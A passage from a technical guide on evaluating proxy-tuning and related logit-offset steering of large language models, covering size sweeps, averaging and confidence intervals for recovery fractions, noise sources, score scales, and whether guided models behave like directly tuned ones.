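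The same thing could happen with offsets. Suppose a small base model scores one token 1 logit above another, and the offset raises the second token by 1.4 logits relative to the first, so the second token wins. If a larger base model ranks the tokens the same way but its logits are 1.5 times as spread out, the gap is 1.5 logits and the same offset no longer reverses the ranking. Recovery would then fall as the base model grew, even if the offset pointed in the right direction, and a higher α would restore it. No published sweep has distinguished this effect from a real failure to transfer.

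### Designing a size sweep

A sweep should vary both the guide and the base model, independently of each other. If researchers change only the guide, they can't distinguish the effect of the size ratio from that of the guide's own ability. If they change only the base model, the size of the tuning gap can change along with the ratio.

The way to compare guides and base models of different sizes that takes the least compute is to tune every model in one family with the same recipe and test every combination in which the guide is no larger than the base model. Each tuned model then serves as a guide for the larger base models and as the reference for its own size. The cells in the table show the size ratio for each combination in a hypothetical family with models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters.

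| Guide | 1B base | 2B base | 4B base | 8B base | 16B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 (check) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2B | | 1 (check) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4B | | | 1 (check) | 2 | 4 |
| 8B | | | | 1 (check) | 2 |
| 16B | | | | | 1 (check) |

Five tuning runs give ten informative pairs, because steering needs no further training. Averages and trend lines should exclude the pairs with a ratio of 1, which test the software and would make recovery look better than it is. Each row shows the effect of a larger base model, and each column shows the effect of a larger guide. If the share recovered is about the same across the four pairs with a ratio of 2, and about the same across the three with a ratio of 4, the ratio is enough to predict recovery without considering the two sizes separately.

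Five sizes is a reasonable minimum. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a smaller number of points was too few to fit a law relating tuning results to model size, and its design for a size trend calls for at least five Qwen3 models. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the design is to measure size by total parameters, active parameters and the geometric mean of the two, then keep whichever fits best. A base model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, is 20, 2 or 6.3 times the size of a 1.5-billion-parameter guide, depending on the measure. Comparing only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, avoids having to choose a measure.

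The same tuning recipe can work better at some sizes than at others. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared tuning algorithms on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that their ranking on GSM8K reversed between 3 and 7 billion. The study tuned all the weights of the smaller models but only a small set of weights added to the largest, so the reversal may not be due to size alone. At 7 billion, scores ranged from 76.4% to 85.8% depending on the algorithm. A sweep should therefore tune all sizes the same way, and ideally repeat a few pairs with a second algorithm to see whether the pattern holds.

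All the models in a sweep, including the untuned ones, need the same decoding settings and equally suitable prompts. The main grid should use α = 1, which keeps the identity valid. A second grid, with α chosen for each pair on questions outside the test set, would show how much of any decline in recovery comes from the strength of the offsets. If recovery falls with the size ratio in the first grid but not in the second, the offsets were too weak for the larger models rather than wrong.

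The benchmarks should have a large tuning gap at every size of base model. GSM8K does not have one for Qwen2.5-32B, because the tuned and untuned models differ by only 2.6 points. Including one test of a narrow change in behaviour, one of reasoning and one of knowledge also helps, because the experiments so far suggest that size affects them differently. The results should show the guided score, the guide's own score and the gain in points next to each recovery fraction, since recovery can fall while the guided model improves.

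Researchers who want to extend the trend to a model they cannot tune should first use results from smaller base models to predict recovery on the largest one they can tune. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) warns that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish that a pattern continues at larger scale. It notes that most successful predictions across scale concern pretraining loss, which changes smoothly with size, but recovery fractions are much less regular. In the five-model family, researchers would fit the trend to the six pairs with base models of up to 8 billion parameters, write down a prediction for each of the four guides on the 16-billion-parameter model, and only then score those four pairs.

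## Averaging over tasks and stating the uncertainty

Most papers test steering on several benchmarks and report one average in the abstract. That average depends on how the researchers combine the tasks, and the recovery fraction on a single task can be far less certain than the scores used to calculate it.

### Four averages of the same five results

Liu and colleagues compute the recovery fraction on each task and take the mean. For Llama 2 70B, the fractions are 97% on AlpacaFarm, 53% on GSM, 100% on ToxiGen, 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA. The table shows the results of other rules for combining the same scores. All its figures are recomputed, with toxicity converted to the percentage of non-toxic replies so that higher is better on every task.

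| Rule | 70B base model | 13B base model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five fractions | 87% | 92% |
| Mean gain divided by mean gap | 90% | 95% |
| Mean of the fractions, with values above 100% counted as 100% | 83% | 91% |
| Median of the five fractions | 97% | 95% |

The apparent effect of base model size also depends on the averaging rule. Recovery is lower for the larger base model than for the smaller one under the first three rules, but higher under the median.

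The plain mean gives every task the same weight, which suits a reader who cares equally about arithmetic and safety. However, one task with a tiny gap can dominate the result. If a sixth benchmark had a tuning gap of one point and steering gained three, its fraction would be 300%, and the mean would rise from 87% to 123%.

Dividing the mean gain by the mean gap would give that sixth benchmark little weight, because each task counts in proportion to its gap. But AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen would then get 62% of the weight, and AlpacaFarm's gap is so large partly because the base model got a bare prompt. This method also requires scores that share a scale and direction. If toxicity were left as a lower-is-better score, the result would be 77% instead of 90%, and a task scored from 0 to 10 would count for little beside one scored from 0 to 100.

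Capping at 100% stops a surplus on one task from hiding a shortfall on another, so it is the best of the four for estimating how much of the benefit of tuning a user would miss. But it biases the average downward, because it removes only the errors that push an estimate above 100%. If the true recovery on a task were 100% and the estimate had a standard error of eight points, the capped value would average about 97%.

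The median is not affected by extreme values, including very poor results. Here it is the AlpacaFarm result, 97%, and it would be the same if steering had recovered nothing on arithmetic.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, warns against averaging individual ratios. In his simulations, such averages were biased and very noisy even when the average denominator was clearly above zero, because a few individual denominators were close to zero. He considered repeated measurements of a single ratio, whereas true recovery can differ between tasks, so his warning is more a reason to exclude tasks with small gaps than to avoid the plain mean.

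No averaging rule is right for every purpose, and readers can apply a different one only if the paper reports the scores for each task. If the abstract gives a single average, it should also give the lowest and highest task results, as in "87% on average, from 53% on arithmetic to 121% on open-ended TruthfulQA".

### How errors in the scores reach the fraction

Write B, G and T for the scores of the base model, the guided model and the tuned reference. The gain is N = G − B, the gap is D = T − B, and the recovery fraction is R = N/D. If the three scores are off by small amounts b, g and t, the fraction is off by roughly

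(g − R × t − (1 − R) × b) / D

The gain and the gap are both measured from the base score, so an error in that score nearly cancels out when recovery is near 100% but not when recovery is low, as the earlier examples with better prompts showed.

Any error in the guided score is divided by the gap, so it changes the fraction more when the gap is small. A guided score that is one point too high raises the fraction by 2.4 percentage points when the gap is 42.2 points, as in the Llama 2 arithmetic test, and by 38 percentage points when the gap is 2.6 points.

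The same reasoning gives an approximate variance:

Var(R) ≈ (Var(N) + R² × Var(D) − 2R × Cov(N, D)) / D²

Var is the variance of an estimate (its squared standard error), and Cov(N, D) measures how much the errors in the gain N and the gap D vary together. Estimating Var(R) this way is called the delta method. The 95% interval is R ± 1.96√Var(R).

When results are available for each question, the standard error of R can be computed without estimating the covariances separately. For each question, let d be the guided model's result minus R times the reference's result and minus (1 − R) times the base model's. The standard error of R is the standard deviation of d across questions, divided by the gap and by the square root of the number of questions.

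If only the published averages are available, we have to treat the three scores as independent. A score p on n questions then has variance p(1 − p)/n, and Cov(N, D) is the variance of the base score. Assuming independence usually makes the interval too wide, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

### When the formula fails

The delta method approximates the ratio with a linear function, which works only if the gap is unlikely to be near zero. Franz recommends it only when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of the denominator. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) adds that users cannot tell from the result when this condition fails, and that the intervals can then be too narrow even with fairly large samples.

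Fieller's method avoids the straight-line approximation. If the true recovery fraction were r, then N − r × D would be zero apart from noise. The method keeps every r for which N − r × D differs from zero by at most 1.96 times its standard error. If the gap D is clearly above zero, these values form a finite interval, usually longer on one side of the estimate. Otherwise, the method may keep all values except those in a finite interval, or all values.

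An interval that contains every number is the correct answer when the data can't rule out a gap of zero, even though it looks like an error. Franz cites a theorem that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio, including the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap, can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount.

### Two small gaps and a large one

The table applies both methods to three published results, treating the scores as independent and counting one answer per question. All intervals are recomputed.

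| Test and base model | Questions | Gap, with standard error | Recovery | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM, Llama 2 70B | 1,319 | 42.2 ± 1.6 | 53% | 46% to 60% | 46% to 60% |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 1,319 | 2.6 ± 0.9 | 85% | 27% to 142% | 25% to 184% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 7.7 ± 7.9 | 123% | −142% to 389% | any value |

The first two rows use the same 1,319 arithmetic problems, but one interval is much wider because the tuning gap behind it is small. The tuned Qwen model solved only about 34 more problems than the untuned one. Ouyang and colleagues' guided model, with a 14-billion-parameter guide, solved about 29 more than the untuned one, so a few lucky answers would change the fraction a lot.

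All three models answered the same questions, so pairing their scores reduces the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one score. Treating the scores as independent makes it about 1.4 times as large. With this rule of thumb, Fieller's interval for the share of the 2.6-point gap recovered shrinks to 44% to 146%, which is still too wide to tell half the gap from all of it. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either side would take about 26,000 questions.

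On AIME 2024, the gap of 7.7 points equals 2.3 of the 30 problems. The untuned 14-billion-parameter model solved two problems in its single greedy run. If it had solved four, the reported 123% would have been about 270%. If it had solved five, it would have beaten both other models, and the formula would have given about 20%.

The "any value" entry in the table is cautious. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the results for the guided model and the reference over 32 runs, and question-level results might make the interval finite. But the published averages do not support a claim that steering beat direct tuning on this kind of problem.

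A rough calculation beforehand can prevent this. If models score around p and the expected gap is D, both as fractions, Wang's rule of thumb and Franz's limit together require at least 9p(1 − p)/D² questions with one answer each. That is about 190 problems for AIME 2024, or more than six years of the competition, and about 700 for the 2.6-point gap. Meeting this minimum makes the delta method usable but doesn't guarantee a precise estimate.

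### Resampling the questions

The paired bootstrap needs no variance formula:

1. Draw as many questions from the test as it contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep the three models' results for each question together.
2. Compute the three scores and the recovery fraction on this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the fractions.
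4. Look at the gaps as well. If more than about 2% of them are zero or negative, discard the interval and use Fieller's method, or report the gain in points.

*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* found that this kind of bootstrap reaches its stated confidence level with smaller samples than the delta method. In Franz's simulations, it also worked when the denominator was clearly above zero and failed when it wasn't. He describes a variant that resamples the quantity in Fieller's method instead of the ratio, and can therefore return an unbounded interval.

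Neither method is reliable on a very small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true score. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often on smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than they should. Bayesian intervals, computed by updating a neutral prior with the results, came close to their stated level.

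Their Bayesian method for scores that are not simple averages could be extended to the recovery fraction. Each question has eight possible patterns of right and wrong answers across three models. One can draw plausible frequencies for these patterns and compute the fraction from each draw. However, a uniform prior would count as eight extra questions, which is negligible for a test with 1,319 questions but too much for one with 30.

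Epidemiologists have the same problem with the "proportion mediated", the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate cause. When the effect is well measured, the choice of method for calculating the interval matters little. In *Mediation analysis of gestational age, congenital heart defects, and infant birth-weight*, shorter pregnancies accounted for 113 grams of a 279-gram difference in birth weight, or 40.5%. The interval was 32% to 49% by the delta method, 35% to 46% by Fieller's and 35% to 47% by the bootstrap. When effects are small, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* advises reporting the indirect effect with its interval instead of the proportion. Here, the indirect effect corresponds to the gain in points.

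Researchers should also average scores before dividing, rather than averaging the fractions from separate runs. *The effect of low childhood income on self-harm in young adulthood* divided the average mediated effect by the average total effect because the ratios within single bootstrap samples were too unstable.

For an average over tasks, the program resamples the questions within each task and applies the chosen averaging rule every time. A rough calculation from the published proxy-tuning scores, again treating them as independent, gives a mean of 87%, plus or minus about five points. The choice of averaging rule changes the result by up to 14 points, so it matters more than the noise in the questions. The five-point interval covers only these five tests. If we make the generous assumption that they are a random sample of all the tasks a user might care about, the interval grows to about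 35 points either way.

### Answers, questions and training runs

An interval is hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of noise it covers. Wang separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which arises because the test could have contained other questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Averaging over repeated answers reduces the prediction noise, but reducing the data noise requires more questions.

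Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when comparing models at ordinary sampling temperatures, so repeated sampling is worth the extra compute. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test on single answers. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers reduces this to between two and four points.

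Prediction noise can be large on small tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 runs for nine models, with the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC. Independent sampling on 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the higher figures may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Even a standard deviation of 5 points would be most of the 7.7-point gap.

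Using 32 runs removes most of this noise from Ouyang and colleagues' sampled scores. For only those 30 problems, with the base model's greedy answers taken as fixed, Fieller's interval for the 123% is no wider than 85% to 185%. The interval is now finite, but it still includes 100% and does not apply to next year's problems. Wang notes that some benchmark papers repeat a test on the same questions and report the spread, which leaves out the data noise.

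Training adds a third source. If a developer tunes the same model twice on the same data with a different random seed, the two versions will score differently. Recent measurements vary widely:

- In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three runs of reinforcement learning on code had standard deviations of at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion.
- *PRIOR* (2026) gives 0.19 points for a 7-billion-parameter model from one starting point and 1.08 from another, each over three runs.
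- For a 4-billion-parameter model, most values in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) lie between one and three points, with a maximum of 6.9 on code.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by more than any change of data or recipe it tested.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The true standard deviation could easily be half the measured value or several times as large.

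If the reference's score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the recovery fraction varies by about 1.3 percentage points on the Llama 2 arithmetic test and about 33 on the GSM8K test with the 2.6-point gap. The guide's training adds more variation. Most papers on steering use one released guide and one released reference, and resampling the questions doesn't measure variation between training runs. The interval is valid for those two models, which is enough for someone downloading the same guide. Someone planning to tune a guide should expect more variation, and a paper that makes claims about a tuning method should train at least the small model several times.

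### Shares with intervals for image and video models

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, November 2026) is an example of good reporting. It studied diffusion models, which make pictures or video by gradually removing noise. Fixed vectors, the same for every prompt, were added to the untuned model's internal activations in place of a small guide. The study measured what share of the gain from reinforcement learning this reproduced, using the same formula as the recovery fraction.

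They generated outputs from all three models with the same prompts and starting noise, then resampled the prompts. The table gives four of their results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model and test | Prompts | Gain from reinforcement learning | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, human preference score | 2,048 | 1.560 (1.521 to 1.599) | 90.8% (89.8% to 91.7%) |
| SD3.5-M, writing text in images | 1,018 | 0.344 (0.319 to 0.369) | 94.4% (90.8% to 97.9%) |
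| Wan2.2-5B, familiar kinds of video task | 250 | 0.080 (0.062 to 0.099) | 89.8% (76.2% to 105.6%) |
| Wan2.2-5B, new kinds of video task | 250 | 0.047 (0.027 to 0.070) | 83.9% (52.7% to 123.7%) |

The interval for the last share runs from half the gain to more than all of it. Without the intervals, that share would look about as reliable as the other three. In the first row, the gain is uncertain by 2.5% either way but the share by only about one percentage point, because a set of prompts that overstates the tuned model's performance also overstates the steered model's.

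Meral and colleagues also checked that there was a gain to recover. They evaluated six public video models tuned with reinforcement learning and calculated shares only for the two whose gain had an interval above zero. Without such a gain, the share can be very uncertain. In a table in their appendix, one set of vectors recovered 23% of the gain on a motion quality score with 64 prompts, with an interval from −225% to 129%.

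The intervals account for variation from the choice of prompts but not from training. To measure variation from training, the researchers fitted the vectors with three seeds. The gains differed by 0.006 on the preference score and 0.011 on text, or roughly 0.4 and 3 percentage points of the share. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning because they used models that others had released.

### Points, log-odds and rewards

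Multiplying all the scores on a task by a constant, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the recovery fraction unchanged because the constants cancel. Any other change of scale alters the fraction.

The most common alternative to a percentage p is its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 10% to 20% counts twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. The table converts the proxy-tuning scores for Llama 2 70B. Both columns are recomputed.

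| Test | Recovery in percentage points | Recovery in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 97% | 95% |
| GSM | 53% | 64% |
| ToxiGen | 100% | undefined |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 65% | 63% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended | 121% | 132% |

The arithmetic result changes most because the base model starts at 9.6%, and log-odds give extra weight to gains from such a low score. On ToxiGen, the guided model and the reference produce no toxic replies, so their log-odds are infinite.

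The same issue arises with reward models, because developers usually train them so that the difference in reward between two replies is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Average rewards therefore behave more like log-odds than like win rates, and they can keep rising after the win rate has almost reached 100%. In the earlier film-review example, this difference alone turned a recovery of 76% into 95%.

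Changing the scorer matters more than changing the scale, because a new scorer may measure a different quality. Meral and colleagues rated the videos from one steered model in several ways. The model recovered 112% of the gain on the preference score they used for their main result, 88% on motion quality and 79% on how well the video matched the text.

Percentage points are the natural scale for accuracy, since each point is a fixed number of questions answered correctly. They are also easier to understand for win rates, but they compress differences between systems that nearly always win. Log-odds are better for comparing those systems, provided no score is exactly 0% or 100%. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. If switching scales would change the recovered fraction by more than the width of its interval, they should report the fraction on both scales.

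## Whether an equal score means equal behaviour

A guided model can match the tuned reference's score and still behave differently. It may get different questions right, decline more questions or write shorter solutions. These differences matter to someone who uses the guided model to learn how a tuned large model would behave, but not to someone who only needs correct answers.

### Truth and information on TruthfulQA

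On open-ended TruthfulQA, where an answer must be both true and informative to count, steering Llama 2 70B recovered 121% of the tuning gap. An answer that declines to take a position can be true but uninformative, in which case it gets no credit. Liu and colleagues also report the two qualities separately. The last two columns, recomputed by subtraction, show how the answers failed.

| Model | True | Informative | Both | True but uninformative | Informative but untrue |
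|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 70B | 60.0% | 93.6% | 53.9% | 6.1% | 39.7% |
| Guided, 70B | 92.3% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 7.2% | 7.7% |
| Tuned reference, 70B | 85.8% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 6.2% | 14.2% |
| Guided, 13B | 90.5% | 91.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| Tuned reference, 13B | 87.3% | 93.0% | 80.4% | 6.9% | 12.6% |

At 70 billion parameters, the guided model scores 6.5 points higher than the reference on truthfulness and 1.0 point lower on informativeness. Liu and colleagues suggest that guidance during decoding may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages. Alternatively, the guided model may decline to answer and hedge more often, which would make its answers less likely to be marked false.

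True but uninformative answers explain little of the difference at this size, accounting for 1.0 of the 6.5 points, or about eight of the 817 questions. At 13 billion parameters they account for half the difference, 1.6 of 3.2 points. Hedging is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a heavily qualified answer can still count as informative.

When Liu and colleagues raised the guidance strength α from 0.2 to 2.0, truthfulness kept rising, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suspect that some guidance helps the model address the question and that too much makes it decline to answer. A fairer comparison would therefore use the α at which the guided model and the reference are equally informative. If the guided model were still more truthful at that α, extra non-answers could not be the reason.

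Other results in the same paper count against the knowledge explanation. In multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where a model must pick an option and hedging gains nothing, the 70-billion-parameter reference scored 68.3% and the guided model 59.2%. On the open-ended questions, the 7-billion-parameter guide, used alone, scored 81.3%, higher than the 70-billion-parameter reference at 79.6%. The small model is unlikely to know more than the large one, so the way it answers probably raises its score, and the offset can pass that way of answering on to the guided model.

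Liu and colleagues also tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The LoRA-tuned model scored 75.3%, compared with 63.1% after full tuning and 62.7% with steering. The model may have lost some knowledge during full tuning, but steering did no better, even though it also left the base model's weights unchanged. The test required an exact match with a listed answer, so differences in format may have contributed to the gap.

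To test the knowledge explanation directly, researchers could collect facts that the base model gets right with a good prompt, ask the guided model and the reference model about them in plain questions, and count how many each gets wrong. To test the rival explanation, they could sort both models' TruthfulQA answers into definite claims, hedged claims and refusals, then compare truthfulness only on questions where both made a definite claim.

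### Which tokens proxy-tuning changes

For the 13-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues took the guided model's most likely token at each position and measured how much more probability the guided model gave it than the base model did. In arithmetic solutions, the average increase was 0.131 on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where it states the result. They conclude that steering contributes more to reasoning than to stating facts.

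Part of this difference may have a simpler cause. Only one number is correct after "16 − 3 =", and the base model probably already gives it a high probability. That leaves less room for an increase than on the left side, where many continuations are reasonable.

For TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most, among those that appeared at least 100 times, include "There" (as in "There is no scientific"), "While" ("While some people may"), "common" ("is a common myth") and "provide" ("I cannot provide"). Some appear in corrections of false assumptions and others in hedges or refusals, so the list is compatible with both explanations of the truthfulness scores. It also fits the emulated fine-tuning result that tuning a small model mostly passes on helpfulness.

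Both analyses compare the guided model with the base model, so they show what steering changed but not whether direct tuning makes the same changes. Running the same analysis on the 13-billion-parameter chat model would show whether the same words gain probability, and by similar amounts.

### What 95% path coverage shows

Ouyang and colleagues included the tuned reference in their token analysis of RAST. They measured the *path coverage rate*, which is the share of tokens in the tuned model's solutions that the untuned model would have ranked first. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 95.22%.

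Such high coverage makes steering with a small offset plausible, because the offset only has to change about one choice in 20. The changes are often slight, too, because the tuned model's preferred token is usually already near the top of the base model's ranking. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) examines the same 32-billion-parameter pair on AIME 2024 and reports that, even where the two models' predictions clearly differed, more than 90% of the tuned model's first choices were among the base model's top three.

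High coverage does not show that the small pair's offset equals the large pair's. An offset of zero would also give 95.22% coverage, because it leaves the base model unchanged. The offset has to be right at the other 4.78% of positions.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured the guided model's coverage, which was 96.37%. Steering therefore reduced disagreement with the reference from 4.78% to 3.63% of tokens, a drop of only 24% (recomputed). If the guide was the 14-billion-parameter model, as in most of the paper's other analyses, the same steering recovered 95% of the score gap on MATH500. In a solution of average length, the guided model would still choose a different token from the reference at about 24 positions, compared with 32 for the base model.

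Many of these departures, such as "so" in place of "thus", may be harmless. A model can also reach the right answer without following the same steps as the reference. Still, 24% and 95% are very different estimates of how much of the tuning has been reproduced by steering.

Two models can also agree on most tokens and still score very differently. The Qwen team let the tuned model write solutions to AIME 2024 problems but used the base model's token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a threshold. Replacing about 29 tokens per solution, or 5%, cut accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, roughly the base model's level.

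In the reverse experiment, the base model wrote the solutions and the tuned model supplied only about 13 tokens per solution. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 5.3% to more than 14%, compared with 12.7% for the tuned model alone. Solutions written almost entirely by the base model can therefore score as well as the tuned model's own.

These figures come from models tuned with reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* reports that tuning the same base model on examples changed its predictions at far more positions, so coverage would probably be lower if the guide and reference were tuned on examples.

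### Repeated attempts and solution length

An average score also doesn't show how a model's successes are distributed across problems. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems, and another solves each problem half the time. Both average 50%, but after ten attempts at each problem, the first has solved only half of them and the second nearly all.

*Pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Ouyang and colleagues computed it for the 32-billion-parameter model with the 14-billion-parameter guide by drawing k of 32 stored solutions at random and averaging ten draws. With repeated attempts, the guided model equalled or beat the tuned reference on all six benchmarks, although its average score per attempt was lower on five of them. On AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench, it sometimes also beat the untuned model, which often does well on pass@k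 because its answers vary so much.

The guided model compared less favourably with the reference when each was scored on its most common answer. It came close on MATH500 and GSM8K but stayed further behind on AIME and AMC. On hard problems, it seems to find the right answer in at least one attempt as often as the reference does, or more often, but that answer is less consistently its most common one. Ouyang and colleagues think that combining models adds diversity. This helps a user who can check every attempt, for example by running tests on code, but is less useful to someone who needs one reliable answer.

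Solution lengths differ too. The table gives the average tokens per solution for the same three models. Its last two columns are recomputed, and "length recovery" applies the recovery formula to these average lengths.

| Benchmark | Base model | Guided model | Tuned reference | Length recovery | Score recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 567 | 592 | 659 | 27% | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,447 | 1,165 | 1,184 | 107% | 62% |
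| AMC | 783 | 864 | 940 | 51% | 74% |
| Minerva | 758 | 606 | 656 | 149% | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,103 | 887 | 992 | 195% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 276 | 298 | 307 | 70% | 85% |

Steering moved solution length toward the reference's every time, but the guided model's solutions were always shorter than the reference's, by 2% to 11%. Recovery in length was only weakly related to recovery in score. The base model used greedy decoding and the others used sampling, which may have affected the base model's lengths but does not affect the comparison between the guided model and the reference.

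The wording of the solutions looks more alike. Ouyang and colleagues counted words that signal branching out, backtracking or checking. Steering raised the frequency of all three kinds, bringing them closer to the reference's, and checking words nearly matched it on Minerva, OlympiadBench and GSM8K. These counts measure how often the guided model mentions checking its work, but not whether its checks find as many mistakes as the reference's.

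### Comparing the offsets

If the small pair's offset matched the large pair's, equal behaviour would follow. But cosine similarity, which Ouyang and colleagues used to compare offsets, is a loose test of equality. It ignores size, so a small pair's offset could have the right direction but be too small. Averaging the cosine over positions gives each the same weight, including the great majority where tuning changed almost nothing. Adding a constant to every logit also changes the cosine but not the probabilities, so it is better to subtract each offset's mean first.

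Adding the same logits to two models can affect them differently. The teacher-and-student experiment in *Hinted Scaling Laws* added the teacher's logits to the student's. Where the two models disagreed, this made the teacher's choice win at 51% of positions for a student with 0.5 billion parameters, but at only 37% for one with 7 billion.

In an older study, *Cross-model Control*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined the offsets themselves. They tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same instructions and plotted how the logits shifted during one answer about the northern lights. The plots look very similar. But when they steered Llama 2 13B with a guide of 110 million parameters, its win rate on AlpacaEval rose only from 5.3% to 10.5%, whereas tuning it with LoRA raised the rate to 75.2%. The same guide lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate from 11.6% to 8.6%.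 The similarity between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters evidently does not extend to a model a hundred times smaller.

Wu and colleagues trained a small model of the same size together with a frozen Llama 2 7B, so that it learned a correction to a large model's logits directly. This guide did much better, raising the 13-billion-parameter model to 39.0%, so the small guide's size was only part of the problem.

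Offsets can also be large where tuning barely changed the small model. Suppose the small model gives tokens X and Y a probability of 0.1% each before tuning, and 0.19% and 0.01% after. All other probabilities stay the same, so its behaviour has hardly changed, but tuning has multiplied the probability of X by 1.9 and that of Y by 0.1. If the large base model gives X and Y 50% each, steering changes these to 95% and 5%, and there is no reason to think that tuning the large model directly would do the same.

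Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, prove the general version for Direct-OPD, which trains a large model on a small pair's log-ratio. They then used the signal only at the 10% of positions in each reply where tuning had most changed the small model's predictions. Compared with the original method, this improved accuracy on new competition problems in seven of eight settings and made no difference in the eighth, with a mean gain of 0.95 points (95% interval 0.40 to 1.54). Much of the offset may therefore be noise in steering too, though their experiments changed the large model's weights instead of steering it.

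### Measuring the distance to the reference

Researchers who have a tuned reference can compare its predictions with the guided model's directly. Both start from the same base logits, which cancel:

log(guided probability / reference probability) = small pair's offset − large pair's offset + constant

Here the large pair's offset is the reference's logits minus the base model's, and the constant is the same for every token at a given position.

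The guide cannot replace the reference in this comparison. *Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difference between a large model and a small tuned one combines what tuning changed with how the two models already differed. While training a large model with Direct-OPD, Feng and colleagues tracked how many of its likely tokens were also likely under the small tuned model. In some pairs of models, this overlap stayed low even though scores rose, so transfer evidently does not require imitating the guide. Their 4-billion-parameter model matched direct reinforcement learning at 63.5% on AIME 2025, but we cannot tell from the overlap whether it solved problems in the same way as a directly trained model.

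Cohen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models with the same base logits is at most a quarter of the squared distance between their offsets, so models with the same offsets must make the same predictions. But the bound is too loose to replace a measurement, since a difference of 0.05 on each of 32,000 tokens would allow a divergence of 20.

To measure how much of the distance to the reference steering closes, researchers can run all the models on solutions the reference wrote and compute KL(reference‖base) and KL(reference‖guided) at every position. If the average is 0.10 for the base model and 0.04 for the guided model, steering has closed 60% of the distance. Most positions barely change, so a second average should cover only those where the base model and the reference clearly differ. The test should also be repeated on text the guided model wrote, because the reference's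 solutions make it predict each token from preceding text that it might never have written.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, is easier to interpret at a single position. Zhao and colleagues note that if it equals d, the two models' probabilities for any token or set of tokens differ by at most √(2d). If d is 0.005, for example, they differ by at most 10 percentage points.

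*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares 66 tuned models with the models they came from. The median divergence was 0.40 bits per byte, against 0.95 for random pairs of the same type and 2.2 for pairs of different types. A guided model 0.40 bits per byte from its reference would be no closer to it than a typical untuned model is to its tuned version. A program that can store only a few logits per position can use the method in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), which takes the tuned model's ten largest logits and rescales both models' probabilities over those ten tokens.

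### Agreement on questions and separate scores

Predictions can differ in ways that never affect an answer, so a paper should also compare answers. If two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, they may succeed on the same 80 or differ on as many as 40. To find out, a paper can count the questions that both models got right, only the guided model got right, only the reference got right, and both got wrong. If answers are sampled, a second run of the reference shows how much disagreement to expect by chance. At this accuracy, two unrelated models would be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions, so models that match no more often than that have little in common beyond their score.

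Splitting the score by type of behaviour shows how the models differ. For format, researchers can count how often each model answers in the requested form. For knowledge, they can use forced-choice questions or score only the attempted answers, provided they also report how many questions each model attempted.

On ToxiGen, the guided 70-billion-parameter model and its reference both produced 0.0% toxic replies, but a model gets that score whether it refuses, objects to the prompt or continues with something harmless. Refusals therefore need their own tests, with harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that nobody could answer.

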